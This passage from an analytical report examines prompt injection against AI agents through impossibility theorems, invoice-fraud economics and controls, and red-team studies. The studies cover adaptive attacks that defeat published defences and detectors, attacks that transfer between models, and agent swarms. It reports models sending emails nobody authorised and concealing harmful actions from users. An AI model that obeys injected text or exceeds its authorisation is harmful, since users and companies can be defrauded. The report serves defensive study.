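The theorem also assumes that f is continuous, that some prompts are safe and others score above the threshold, and that the prompts form a connected space (one that doesn't split into separate pieces). The proof checker Lean has verified the theorem, so the only question is whether its assumptions describe real defences.

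A one-dimensional example shows every step of the proof. Let the prompts be the numbers from 0 to 1, let f(x) = x, and let the threshold be 0.5. The rewriter must leave 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged, because they are safe. Because the rewriter is continuous, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged. But 0.5 is exactly at the threshold and does not count as safe, so the rewriter has failed.

The rewriter need not fail on any other prompt. For example, it could replace every x above 0.5 with 1 − x, so that 0.6 becomes 0.4. This rule is continuous, leaves all safe prompts unchanged and makes every other prompt safe except 0.5 itself. If a score of exactly 0.5 counted as safe, the rewriter would never fail. The basic theorem guarantees a failure only at the threshold, and Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that this does no harm if behaviour at the threshold is harmless. An operator can arrange that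 by setting the threshold slightly stricter than necessary.

A second theorem shows that prompts near the one at the threshold also stay near the threshold after rewriting, provided that neither the score nor the rewriter changes too abruptly. These prompts may still end up on the safe side.

To prove that some prompts remain clearly unsafe, Bhatt and colleagues need a condition on slopes. Let G be the rate at which the score rises as one moves from the threshold into the unsafe region. Let K be the most by which the rewriter can stretch the distance between two prompts, and let ℓ be the fastest rate at which the score changes between a prompt and its rewritten version. Some prompts stay unsafe if

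G > ℓ(K + 1).

In the one-dimensional example, G, ℓ and K are all 1, so the condition fails because it would require 1 to be greater than 2. The condition can hold only if ℓ is small compared with G, meaning the rewriter moves prompts in directions that barely lower their scores. A rewriter that moves prompts in directions that lower their scores more can avoid the condition. So the theorem shows that continuous rewriters leave clearly unsafe prompts behind if they lower scores too little, but it doesn't show that all continuous rewriters do.

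The experiments fit this reading. Bhatt and colleagues placed prompts on a grid according to how indirectly they asked for something unsafe and how much authority they claimed, and scored the responses of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. Of the 82 grid cells with data, 66 were unsafe. In the main comparison, the rewriter left every prompt unchanged so, as expected, the same 66 cells were still unsafe afterwards. A more informative test used a smooth rewriter that moved prompts across the grid in a direction that hardly affected the score. The theorem predicted that at least 3 particular cells would remain unsafe, and they did, along with 65 others.

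They also simulated rewriters that could jump from one cell to another, which the theorem does not cover. When jumps were limited to one step, 55 cells remained unsafe, compared with 3 at a limit of five steps and none at eight. These are calculations on a map of scores, and a real program would have to write a suitable new prompt for each jump, but they show that the obstacle disappears when the rewriter need not be continuous. For GPT-5 Mini, no prompt scored above the threshold of 0.5 even before rewriting, so the theorem placed no limit on what a rewriter could achieve.

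There is little reason to expect continuity in text, because actual prompts do not form a connected space. No prompt lies halfway between "now" and "not", for example. Bhatt and colleagues reply that a continuous function can always be drawn through a finite set of measured scores. That is true, but the point at which the rewriter must then fail may lie between real prompts, so an attacker could not send it.

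They also prove a version for finite sets of prompts, which needs no continuity. Here a rewriter can leave safe prompts unchanged and make every response safe, but only if it sometimes turns two different prompts into the same one, because each unsafe prompt must become a safe prompt that itself stays unchanged. For the invoice agent, this would mean replacing a manipulated invoice with a clean one, which is what the company wants. But the agent could then no longer tell that there had been an attack, so the company would have to record suspicious invoices before the rewriting. Somebody also has to build a rewriter that recognises every unsafe prompt, and the theorem does not show how hard that is.

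Bhatt and colleagues extend the basic result to conversations and to some rewriters that act at random, again with a guarantee only at the threshold. They explicitly exclude systems that may reject a prompt, filters that check the model's output, further training, changes to the model's design and human review. These exclusions cover most of what a company would use. Filtering invoices is easier if the filter can send doubtful documents to a clerk than if it must rewrite every document into a harmless one. Filters that may reject prompts also have limits. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under cryptographic assumptions, some models cannot be made safe by filters much weaker than themselves, though these models are contrived.

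### Instructions and data in one representation

The NCSC attributed prompt injection to language models receiving their instructions and data as one sequence of tokens. In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) try to turn this explanation into a theorem. Their June paper concludes that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible for any model that processes trusted and untrusted text together, unless its design enforces a separation between the two.

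They define security as a kind of consistency. If two untrusted texts have the same meaning, the model's decisions about refusing requests, using tools and storing information should be the same for both. Rewording an invoice, or writing it in an unusual character encoding, should not affect whether the agent pays it. The argument for impossibility has three parts:

1. The model cannot always tell who wrote a token. It converts each token into a list of numbers, and the word "pay" gets the same list whether it comes from the operator or a stranger.
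2. Untrusted text influences the model's decisions, because the model combines information from all the tokens it reads.
3. Any meaning can be expressed in a practically unlimited number of ways, but training covers only finitely many of them. Correct behaviour on those does not guarantee correct behaviour on the rest.

The first part is weaker than it looks. If a model had to guess the author of a piece of text from its internal representation, and both kinds of author were equally common, the lowest possible error rate would be

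½(1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, is 1 if the representations of trusted and untrusted text never overlap and 0 if they are distributed identically. At a TV of 0.9, the model would be wrong 5% of the time. For single tokens out of context, overlap is certain. Pant and colleagues found that 62% to 82% of the tokens in collections of operators' instructions also appeared in users' messages. But a model can use a token's position and surroundings to work out where it came from, and for representations that include this context, the overlap is an assumption of the proof.

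Pant and colleagues support the assumption with measurements on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. A statistical measure of the difference between the representations of instructions and user messages was 0.61 near the input, 0.91 in an early layer and 0.76 in the last layer. They interpret these values as substantial overlap. However, the measure also depends on how far apart the representations are, so two sets that do not overlap could produce the same values.

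The result depends mostly on the third part, where the proof shows little more than its premise. The theorem assumes that nothing except finite training makes the model consistent. Good behaviour on finitely many examples does not logically guarantee good behaviour on all others. Likewise, testing a calculator on a thousand sums does not guarantee that it will always add correctly, yet it may still do so. The last step of the proof takes the statement that training cannot guarantee consistency for some pair of texts and wrongly infers that consistency fails for that pair.

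Sharing one representation between instructions and data does not by itself force a model to fail. Suppose training produces a model with this shared representation that reads every invoice and refuses to pay any of them. The untrusted text still enters the calculation, but the decision is the same for all texts, so the model is consistent, though useless. The theorem also leaves open whether someone could prove a useful model consistent by analysing its parameters, since that guarantee would come from mathematics and not from training examples.

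The definition of security also fits prompt injection poorly. A model that obeys every instruction it finds in an invoice, however the instruction is phrased, is consistent but insecure. An agent that pays ordinary invoices but passes oddly formatted ones to a clerk treats two texts with the same meaning differently, yet this does not help a fraudster.

In a behavioural test, Pant and colleagues tried five known types of attack on two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and both refused every harmful request. The attacks changed the length and wording of the answers, which shows that untrusted text influenced the output. They acknowledge that this does not violate their strict definition, because the decision to refuse stayed the same. Other researchers have found meaningless strings of characters that make trained models comply with requests they would otherwise refuse, which does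 violate the definition. These strings are better evidence than the theorem that current models are inconsistent, but they do not show that every future model must be.

These objections do not undermine the paper's practical advice. If nobody can prove that a model will treat untrusted text correctly, it makes sense to let something outside the model decide which payments to allow, and Pant and colleagues explicitly exclude such designs from their theorem. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a machine-checked guarantee against a defined class of injections for one such design, which permanently removes certain tools from an agent once it has read untrusted content.

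An agent that can separate instructions from data may still receive false data. Even if it always knew when a supplier had written a sentence, it could not tell from the sentence alone whether the supplier had really changed banks. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) bases a different impossibility theorem on situations that an agent cannot tell apart.

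## Decisions that rest on claims the agent cannot check

Suppose an email tells the invoice agent that a supplier has changed banks and asks it to send this month's payment to the new account. The agent should comply if the supplier has changed banks and refuse if a fraudster wrote the email. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Sahar Abdelnabi and Eugene Bagdasarian, May 2026) proves that an agent that cannot check such a claim must risk either obeying a fraudulent request or refusing a legitimate one.

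### The theorem and its proof

The theorem compares two situations. In the genuine one, the supplier has changed banks and the agent should pay. In the forged one, an attacker has produced the same request and the agent should not pay. The theorem assumes that everything the agent can use to decide is identical in both: the email, its own memory, earlier correspondence and the results of any checks.

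Let p be the probability that the agent pays when it observes this. Since it has nothing else to go on, p is the same in both situations. In the forged situation paying is the error, so the probability of an error is p. In the genuine situation refusing is the error, so the probability is 1 − p. The two add up to

p + (1 − p) = 1.

The agent's chance of being wrong is therefore at least 50% in at least one of the two situations. If it always responds to the same observation in the same way, it is certain to be wrong in one of them.

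The proof doesn't require a measure of distance, a large number of dimensions or any assumption about how the agent learned, so it applies directly to language-model agents. It also applies to people, since every step still holds if a clerk takes the agent's place. Greater intelligence doesn't help, because the theorem is about cases where there is no further detail for a cleverer agent to notice.

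Most real forgeries leave traces. A standard result in statistics extends the theorem to them. It uses the total variation distance (TV) from the previous section, measured here between genuine and forged requests as the agent sees them. The share of forged requests the agent pays plus the share of genuine requests it refuses must be at least 1 − TV. Perfect forgeries have a TV of 0, which gives the original theorem.

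The theorem applies only if an indistinguishable pair exists, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian stress that they do not prove this for every deployment. Whether one exists depends on what the agent can verify, what the attacker can control and which rule determines whether an action is appropriate. If the agent gets the supplier's true account number from a trusted source, the two situations no longer look the same and the theorem doesn't apply. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect that fully autonomous agents will face such pairs more and more often, because attackers can invent endless situations and each method of verification covers only some of them. That is plausible, but a company mainly needs to rule out indistinguishable pairs for the actions that could do serious damage.

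The theorem also fixes only the sum of the two error probabilities, and one error may do much more harm than the other. An agent that never pays on an unverified claim (p = 0) stops every forgery but turns down every genuine request of this kind. If turning a request down means passing it to a clerk who phones the supplier, the delay may be only a few minutes. Deciding at random is a poor compromise. If the agent paid each such request with a probability of one in ten, a fraudster who sent ten of them would have a 65% chance of getting at least one payment.

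### Experiments with an email assistant

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested how language models treat claims of authority they cannot verify. They generated thousands of business emails to an assistant that could read its user's mail and send replies. Some emails falsely claimed that the assistant already had permission to reply. The user had asked only for something like a summary, so sending any email was a violation.

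The main experiment used a sample of 150 of these scenarios, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from Anthropic, as the assistant. It sent an unauthorised email in one of the 150 scenarios (0.67%). In an adaptive attack, another copy of the same model then rewrote the email after seeing how the assistant had responded. The attacker could make three separate series of up to 15 attempts in each scenario. The success rate rose to 96.7%, and the attacker's first email succeeded in 61.4% of cases.

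The emails also worked on models they were not written for. The best ones, unchanged, succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases, GPT-5.2 in 89.3%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6%. An attacker could therefore prepare an email on one model and send it to a company that uses another.

The jump from 0.67% to 96.7% shows that a test with fixed emails reveals little about the risk from an attacker who keeps trying, but it does not show that these failures were unavoidable. The user had not authorised any replies, and the claim of permission came in an email from someone else, so refusing was correct in every scenario. In one example, Sonnet's written reasoning shows that it mistook the sender's claim for the user's own instruction, even though it had the information to tell them apart. The experimenters had also told the assistant to send emails when appropriate without asking the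 user first, which ruled out the easiest check.

Some models sent unauthorised replies almost as often when an email made no false claim of permission. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, sent them to 54.0% of the emails that claimed permission and 49.8% of those that didn't. A version trained to resist prompt injection did worse, at 88.2% and 85.1%. As one explanation, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that the training taught it to resist the typical wording of injected commands, which these emails did not contain.

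A separate test involved no attacker. In each of 100 scenarios from 50 professional fields, a colleague's message requested an internal task that the user had authorised and an email to an outsider that the user had not. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Sonnet in 6%. When the user added that external communication required their approval, the violations disappeared for GPT-5.4 and Sonnet and fell to 12% for GPT-5.2. All three still completed the internal task in nearly every case. An explicit boundary is thus a simple remedy when an agent misunderstands what it is authorised to do. But nobody tried to persuade the models to ignore the boundary, so the test does not show how well it would withstand adaptive attacks like those in the next section.

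### What a check is worth

Suppose that 1% of the payment requests an agent receives are forgeries. Paying a forged request costs the company €50,000, and paying a genuine one is worth €200, for example because the supplier gives a discount for prompt payment. If the agent cannot tell them apart and pays them all, the average result per request is

0.99 × €200 − 0.01 × €50,000 = €198 − €500 = −€302.

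The agent makes the right decision 99% of the time and still loses money. It would do better to refuse everything and earn nothing. Paying at random with probability p would lose €302 × p on average, so any mix of paying and refusing also loses money.

Now suppose that a reliable check costs €10 per request. The agent pays only the genuine requests, and the average result becomes

€198 − €10 = €188.

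The check doesn't have to be perfect. If it missed one forgery in ten, the average would fall by €50, to €138. Refusing every request would be better for the company only if the check missed more than about 38% of forgeries.

A forgery rate of 1% is high for payments in general. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026) reports that fraud affects about 1 in 10,000 Irish payments. The table shows the average result per request at three rates.

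| Share of forged requests | Pay everything unchecked | Check everything |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −€302.00 | €188.00 |
| 1 in 1,000 | €149.80 | €189.80 |
| 1 in 10,000 | €194.98 | €189.98 |

A €10 check that prevents a €50,000 loss pays for itself if more than 1 request in 5,000 is a forgery. At the Irish rate, checking every request would cost more than it saved, but the company can instead check only the riskiest ones. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 requests name a new bank account, and the one forgery is among them. Checking those 100 costs €1,000 and prevents the €50,000 loss, whereas checking all 10,000 would cost €100,000.

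The company also can't assume the rate will stay the same. The Irish figure reflects what fraudsters achieve against today's defences. If they learned that one company's agent paid every plausible request, they would soon send that company many more forgeries.

### How often people are deceived

Companies already lose large sums to forged requests. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 24,768 complaints of business email compromise, in which criminals typically pose as a supplier or an executive to redirect a payment. The losses came to $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint. The true total is probably higher because, as the news site CyberScoop noted, the FBI's figures include only crimes that victims report to it.

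British losses per case are smaller. According to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), businesses lost £28.0 million in 1,217 cases of invoice and mandate fraud in 2025, or about £23,000 per case. Fraudsters who posed as a chief executive or another senior official took just over £28,000 on average. The €50,000 in the example is between the British and American averages.

The British figures also show that losses can fall substantially even though perfect forgeries remain possible. Invoice and mandate fraud, including cases against private customers, cost £68.8 million in 2020 and £41.3 million in 2025, and the number of cases fell by half. UK Finance attributes the decline to the industry's investment in fraud prevention and to better-informed customers.

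The best evidence on how often people fall for deception comes from employers who send their staff fake phishing emails and count who clicks the link. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed a 2023 trial of this kind with 19,789 employees of a Californian hospital system. The share who clicked ranged from 1.8% to 30.8%, depending on the email. About 10% clicked in the first month, and after eight monthly emails 56% had clicked at least once. Training lowered the share who clicked by only 1.7 percentage points on average.

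Other measurements differ widely, so there is no single human error rate to hold agents to. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) reports that university employees clicked on 12.47% of 192,840 test emails between 2016 and 2020. Employees who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had not. The 2026 data breach report by the telecoms company Verizon gives a much lower median of 1.4%, according to Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR*.

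*The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) nevertheless compares the two. It puts human failure rates at roughly 9% to 20% and finds that email agents can fail more than 97% of the time. But the agents' figure comes from a deliberate search for operator instructions that made them perform badly, while the people faced routine tests. The 96.7% in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiment is just as hard to compare with human rates, because the attacker had up to 45 attempts and could learn from each response, while the hospital staff faced no such series of adapted emails.

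The mistakes also differ in seriousness. Clicking on a link is less serious than sending money, and only 2.99% of the university employees entered their login details when a test email led to a page that asked for them. The *Payments Fraud and Control Survey Report* (AFP, 2026) gives a figure closer to the invoice agent's task. It is based on the Association for Financial Professionals' survey of 465 corporate treasury staff, and it puts the success rate of payment fraud against organisations at 20 in 100 attempts. None of these studies compared agents and people under equal conditions, so we can't tell from them whether agents are easier to deceive.

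Sources also disagree about whether prompt injection is comparable to deceiving a person. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that the most effective prompt injections increasingly resemble the tricks fraudsters use on people, so detecting one is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. OpenAI recommends placing an agent under the same controls as a human employee in the same position, such as a customer-service worker who can refund only limited amounts. The technology site The Decoder had called an earlier version of this comparison misleading, because scams exploit human inattention and trust, while prompt injection exploits a technical flaw in language models.

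The objection holds for attacks in which a model obeys a command it finds in an invoice, since hardly any clerk would do that. It does not apply to a perfect forgery of a supplier's email, because both the clerk and the agent lack the information they need to detect it.

### Calling back

When a supplier emails new bank details, a careful clerk phones the supplier to confirm them. In the AFP survey, 94% of organisations verify transfer requests by calling an authorised contact on a number from official records. This was the highest rated of the survey's eight precautions, and 63% called it very effective, compared with 42% for staff training. These ratings are treasury staff's opinions, not measured effects.

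The phone number used to check a request has to come from a source the attacker cannot tamper with. One company in the survey called the number given in a fraudster's email, and the person who answered confirmed the false bank details. The company avoided a loss only because its system failed to record the new details correctly and the fraudster's account later rejected a second payment. The call was worthless as a check because someone would have confirmed the details whether the request was genuine or forged.

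An agent can call suppliers back if the company gives it a way to contact them and a list of contacts that incoming emails cannot change. It might do so more reliably than a busy clerk. Digital signatures can provide part of the same protection by proving which email account a message came from. However, they do not reveal whether a criminal has taken over that account, so a large payment to a new bank account still needs confirmation by another route.

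### Knowing the client

A clerk who has dealt with a supplier for years may notice when a request is out of character. An agent can learn some of what the clerk knows from records of earlier dealings. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested this in 300 simulated assignments. In each, the user had allowed the agent to handle certain kinds of request from a particular person, who then asked for something outside those limits.

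Without history, the three models carried out the forbidden request in 30% to 36% of cases. After one to ten legitimate requests from the same person, the rate fell to 7.0% for Sonnet, but only to 24.2% for Gemini 3 Pro and 24.5% for GPT-5.4. The models still carried out at least 93% of legitimate requests, so general reluctance to act does not explain the drop. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian warn that an attacker who takes part in the early exchanges could use them to shape what the agent later treats as normal.

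Familiarity can mislead people too. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) is a survey experiment with phishing emails written by a language model. Participants found the most personalised emails the most convincing, although wrong or vague details made them suspicious. The study recommends treating personal details as claims to verify. A forger may also know the correspondence as well as the clerk does, since 39% of organisations in the AFP survey receive genuine emails that fraudsters have intercepted.

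### A second signature

In the AFP survey, 94% of organisations require a senior manager to approve payments above a certain amount, and 52% rate this as very effective. A second approver helps most when they know something the first does not. In one case from the survey, a scammer took over a supplier's mailbox and sent invoices that passed every approval step. If all the approvers see only the same convincing invoice, the theorem applies to the group just as it does to one clerk.

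The value of a second signature depends on who gives it. A second copy of the same model reading the same email adds no information and, as the section on human oversight explains, probably shares the first copy's weaknesses. A manager who reads only the agent's summary knows even less about the request than the agent does. But a manager who spoke to the supplier yesterday and heard nothing about a new bank may stop the payment.

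Waiting can also bring in new information. AFP advises companies to set standard payment times and look closely at urgent requests, since a delay gives the real supplier a chance to object. Agents can wait as easily as people if their instructions allow it.

Sometimes the company can neither call to check nor delay, as when a client insists that a deal will collapse unless the company pays within the hour. The company then has to choose which error to risk, and it can set a limit on unchecked payments in advance. In the earlier example, where 1% of requests are forged and the company gains €200 from each genuine payment, paying unchecked makes money on average only if a forgery would cost less than €19,800.

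## Experiments that attack language-model agents

An agent faced with a perfect forgery lacks the information it needs to refuse. Most experiments test an easier task, ignoring an instruction in a document that the user never gave. An agent could get every scenario right, so these experiments measure how often current models make avoidable mistakes.

### How a test works

A test scenario needs a user's task, a set of tools, a place for planted text and a goal for the attacker. For example, the user asks an assistant to look for urgent messages, and the assistant has tools for reading, sending and labelling email. The attacker controls one message in the inbox and succeeds if the assistant marks a reminder about a contract deadline as read. The experimenters also decide how many attempts the attacker gets and what the attacker sees after each one, and a success rate is hard to interpret without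 these details.

AgentDojo, published in 2024, is the most popular collection of scenarios, with 97 user tasks covering banking, travel, workplace chat and office work. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang et al., 2026) explains why such tests must also record whether the agent finishes the user's task. An agent can deal with a jailbreak by refusing the whole request, but after a prompt injection it has to ignore the planted text and still use the rest of the document.

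AgentDojo's original attacks use the same planted text against every agent. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-2025 these attacks no longer worked on new frontier models.

### Adaptive attacks on twelve defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks like the one on the email assistant. Two of the defences were mainly against jailbreaks and the rest mainly against prompt injection. In most of the attacks, a program wrote a candidate text, scored the defended model's response and used the score to write better candidates. The papers that introduced the defences had mostly reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

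Two of the defences only change what the agent reads, one by marking which text is trusted and the other by repeating the user's request after the untrusted content. Against these defences, AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore planted instructions, adaptive attacks raised the success rate from 2% to 96%. Four other defences use a separate program to detect attacks. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of these and 71% of the time against the fourth.

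A defence called MELON runs the agent a second time, with a harmless summarising task in place of the user's request. If the agent takes the same actions again, the document must have caused them, and MELON raises an alarm. Attackers succeeded 76% of the time when they knew nothing about this mechanism and 95% of the time when they knew exactly how it worked. A company therefore can't rely on keeping such a defence secret.

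These results show that the defences can fail, but not how much effort an attacker would need. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers a lot of computing power, and the programs that attacked the detectors could see each detector's confidence score, which a fraudster normally could not. However, stronger attackers than these programs exist. More than 500 people took part in an online competition against some of the defences. In a subset of scenarios, they collectively succeeded every time, while a search program succeeded in 69%. Because that comparison pools the efforts of hundreds of people, a typical person may not beat the program, but the program's results still understate the danger.

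### Public contests

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger contest that followed. The security company Gray Swan AI ran it with several AI laboratories and British and American government institutes. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios, including the one about the contract deadline. An attack generally counted only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final message. In total, 8,648 attacks succeeded, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

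These are shares of all attempts, including clumsy ones and first drafts. Contestants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro at least once in every one of the 37 scenarios in the two main rounds, and Opus 4.5 in 13 of them (35%). For a company that faces many attackers, the share of scenarios broken is closer to the risk, because one success may be enough. However, the contestants could read the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action the agent had to take, which most outsiders can't do.

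The organisers then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, worked on Opus 4.5. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks covered 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models. An attacker who gets past a strong model can therefore expect to get past weaker ones too, but testing a strong model only with attacks that broke weak ones reveals little about its robustness.

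### An attack by teams of AI agents

Newer models resist most of what the contestants found. Kurakin and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, report that attacks transferred from the contest succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. Their study of November 2026 investigated whether this means that the problem is solved. (One of them, Saeed Mahloujifar, also helped to prove the general concentration theorem described earlier.)

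The experiment used 100 scenarios with 249 invented tools from 53 fields. The user's task and the attacker's goal belong to different fields. The attacker plants text in the result of the last tool the agent used for the user's task, and the attack succeeds only if the agent's next step calls the tool the attacker wants with almost exactly the right details. In one scenario, the user books a tutoring session and the attacker tries to make the agent enter blood pressure and heart rate readings in a health record.

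The researchers chose harmless goals, such as entering a heart rate, for two reasons. First, a model given an openly malicious goal may accept the planted instruction but then refuse because the action is dangerous. The test would count this as resistance, even though the model had treated a stranger's text as a command. Second, harmless steps can add up to harm. Listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are all routine administration, but together they amount to a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment.

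The first reason is especially relevant to AI professionals, because their most damaging actions often look like ordinary work. A fraudulent payment looks much like the hundreds of payments an invoice agent makes every week, so knowing that theft is wrong may not help the agent spot it. But the results don't measure how often agents would make fraudulent payments, because a model that enters an unrequested heart rate might still refuse to send €50,000 to a stranger.

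The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents in eight teams. Each agent could test 20 texts per scenario, for a total of 320 attempts. After each attempt, the agent received a score, with partial credit for a call to the right tool with the wrong details. The agents shared notes within their teams and could look up the others' best attempts. In the main experiment, all 16 ran on Gemini 4 Argon, Google's strongest model in the study. The table shows the share of scenarios in which every attack failed.

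| Model under attack | Resisted 150 attempts | Resisted up to 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 1% | 1% |

Attacks succeeded against even the most robust model in about a third of the scenarios, and against the three open models at the bottom of the table in nearly all of them. Google's models ran without their safety classifiers and without the separate prompt-injection defences that Google's products use, so the table shows their results without those protections.

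In one smaller experiment, Kurakin and colleagues attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash with the product defences on. Using GLM-5.3 as the attacker and 25 attempts, they broke 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios (7.5%), compared with 99% of scenarios for the bare model. But the attacker was also weaker, had fewer attempts and pursued AgentDojo's openly malicious goals, so the experiment doesn't show how much the product defences contributed to the lower rate.

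Stronger attackers succeeded much more often. When the attacking agents ran on any of three smaller Gemini models, Gemini 4 Argon resisted 150 attempts in 99% or 100% of scenarios. A company that tested it only with those attackers would have found it practically immune and missed its vulnerability to a model as capable as itself. The attackers' success roughly followed their scores on a separate test of hacking ability, so an unchanged agent may become less safe as AI gets better at hacking.

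Attackers succeed even more often when they learn from one target to the next. In the main experiment, the attacking teams used a fixed library of strategies. In another run, they started with an empty library and added to it after each success. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, 34% of scenarios withstood 150 attempts with the fixed library, but only 5% did with the growing one. Kurakin and colleagues didn't report this variant for Gemini 4 Argon, so its 87% and 66% may also overstate its robustness.

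### Figures from the laboratories

AI companies publish some test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives figures from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. On a benchmark by Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8. The success rates against two other Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, were 2.6% and 2.8%. In tests of Opus 5 as a browser agent, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios.

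The September cards report further progress. Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on an external prompt-injection benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model roughly matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test in the card, but was more likely than earlier models to follow certain malicious instructions. As a coding and computer-use agent, it also refused malicious requests least often of the models tested. Resistance to prompt injection can therefore improve even as a model becomes more willing to help malicious users.

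No successful attacks in 129 scenarios is a good result, but it is compatible with a substantial risk. If attacks of this kind succeeded 2.3% of the time, 129 scenarios would still produce no successes about one time in twenty. At that rate, an agent that met 1,000 such attacks would fall for about 23. This calculation also assumes that future attacks will resemble the tested ones, and attackers have good reason to design different ones. Kurakin and colleagues tested no Claude models, so their results don't show how Opus 5 would fare against a group of strong AI attackers. Gemini 4 Argon's record suggests that a low success rate for older attacks is weak evidence about new ones.

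Tests also miss some types of manipulation. *Voluntary Servitude* (2026) points out that the usual benchmarks test only planted commands, and that defences aimed at these benchmarks detect only commands. An invented safety warning about one supplier might lead a purchasing agent to choose another, even though the warning contains no command. An agent that passes every such test may still be easy to mislead with false information.

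### Repeated attempts

Suppose that each attempt on an agent succeeds with probability p and that the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is then

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt is independent and has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 14% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts and a 63% chance in 100.

The formula shows the danger of persistence, but it predicts poorly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates at three points for strong attacks from a Gray Swan benchmark. The table compares these rates with the formula's predictions from the first rate.

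| Attempts | Measured success | Formula with p = 4.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

The formula predicts that attackers will succeed in almost every scenario within 100 attempts, but they failed in more than a third. This is probably because some scenarios are much harder to break than others. In an extreme case, every attempt succeeds in one scenario out of 100 and no attempt succeeds in the other 99. The success rate is then 1% after one attempt and still 1% after 100. As long as the attempts within each scenario are independent, differences between scenarios can only make the true success rate lower than the formula predicts.

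The formula underestimates the risk when attackers learn from their failures. Attackers broke Gemini 4 Argon in 13 of the 100 scenarios during the first 150 attempts. If they had kept succeeding at the same rate, the remaining 170 attempts would have broken about 13 more, but they broke 21 more. Because the formula can err in either direction, and testers can't tell which from a single-attempt success rate, they have to measure success at each number of attempts, up to the largest number that a real attacker could make.

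In the contest, the number of successful attacks against each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign of levelling off. Continuing a conversation over several turns can also make jailbreaks more successful. VentureBeat reported in March 2026 that outside testers had raised their success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 4.3% to 78.5% this way, and noted that OpenAI's system card gave no comparable figures.

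A company can partly control how many attempts a fraudster gets. It would probably notice someone who sent it 320 manipulated invoices. But anyone who can buy access to the same model can practise in private and send only the version that works. Practising on a different model may be enough, since attacks transferred between models in the contest and in the email experiments with forged approval. So a company that limits or monitors incoming messages can catch crude attempts, but an attacker may have tested and refined an attack before sending the first message.

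### Larger models and longer reasoning

Within one family of models, larger ones tend to be harder to hijack. In the contest, 1.3% of attempts succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of its family, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.5. Between families, general ability is a poor predictor of resistance to attack. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation (−0.31) between the rate at which attacks on a model succeeded and its score on a difficult science exam, and this could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, an open Chinese model, both scored around 85% on the exam, but attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often as attacks on Kimi K2. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's training matters more than its ability.

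Making a model larger can increase the computation an attack needs without preventing the attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues measured the computation needed to jailbreak three small models of the same family. An attack that uses the model's internal calculations needed 20 times as much computation to succeed half the time on the 7-billion-parameter model as on the 0.5-billion-parameter one. An attack based on ready-made templates, which needs much less computation, needed only 2.8 times as much on the larger model. After ten attempts, the template attack had succeeded in 99% of cases on the smallest model and 94% on the largest, so an attacker would use templates.

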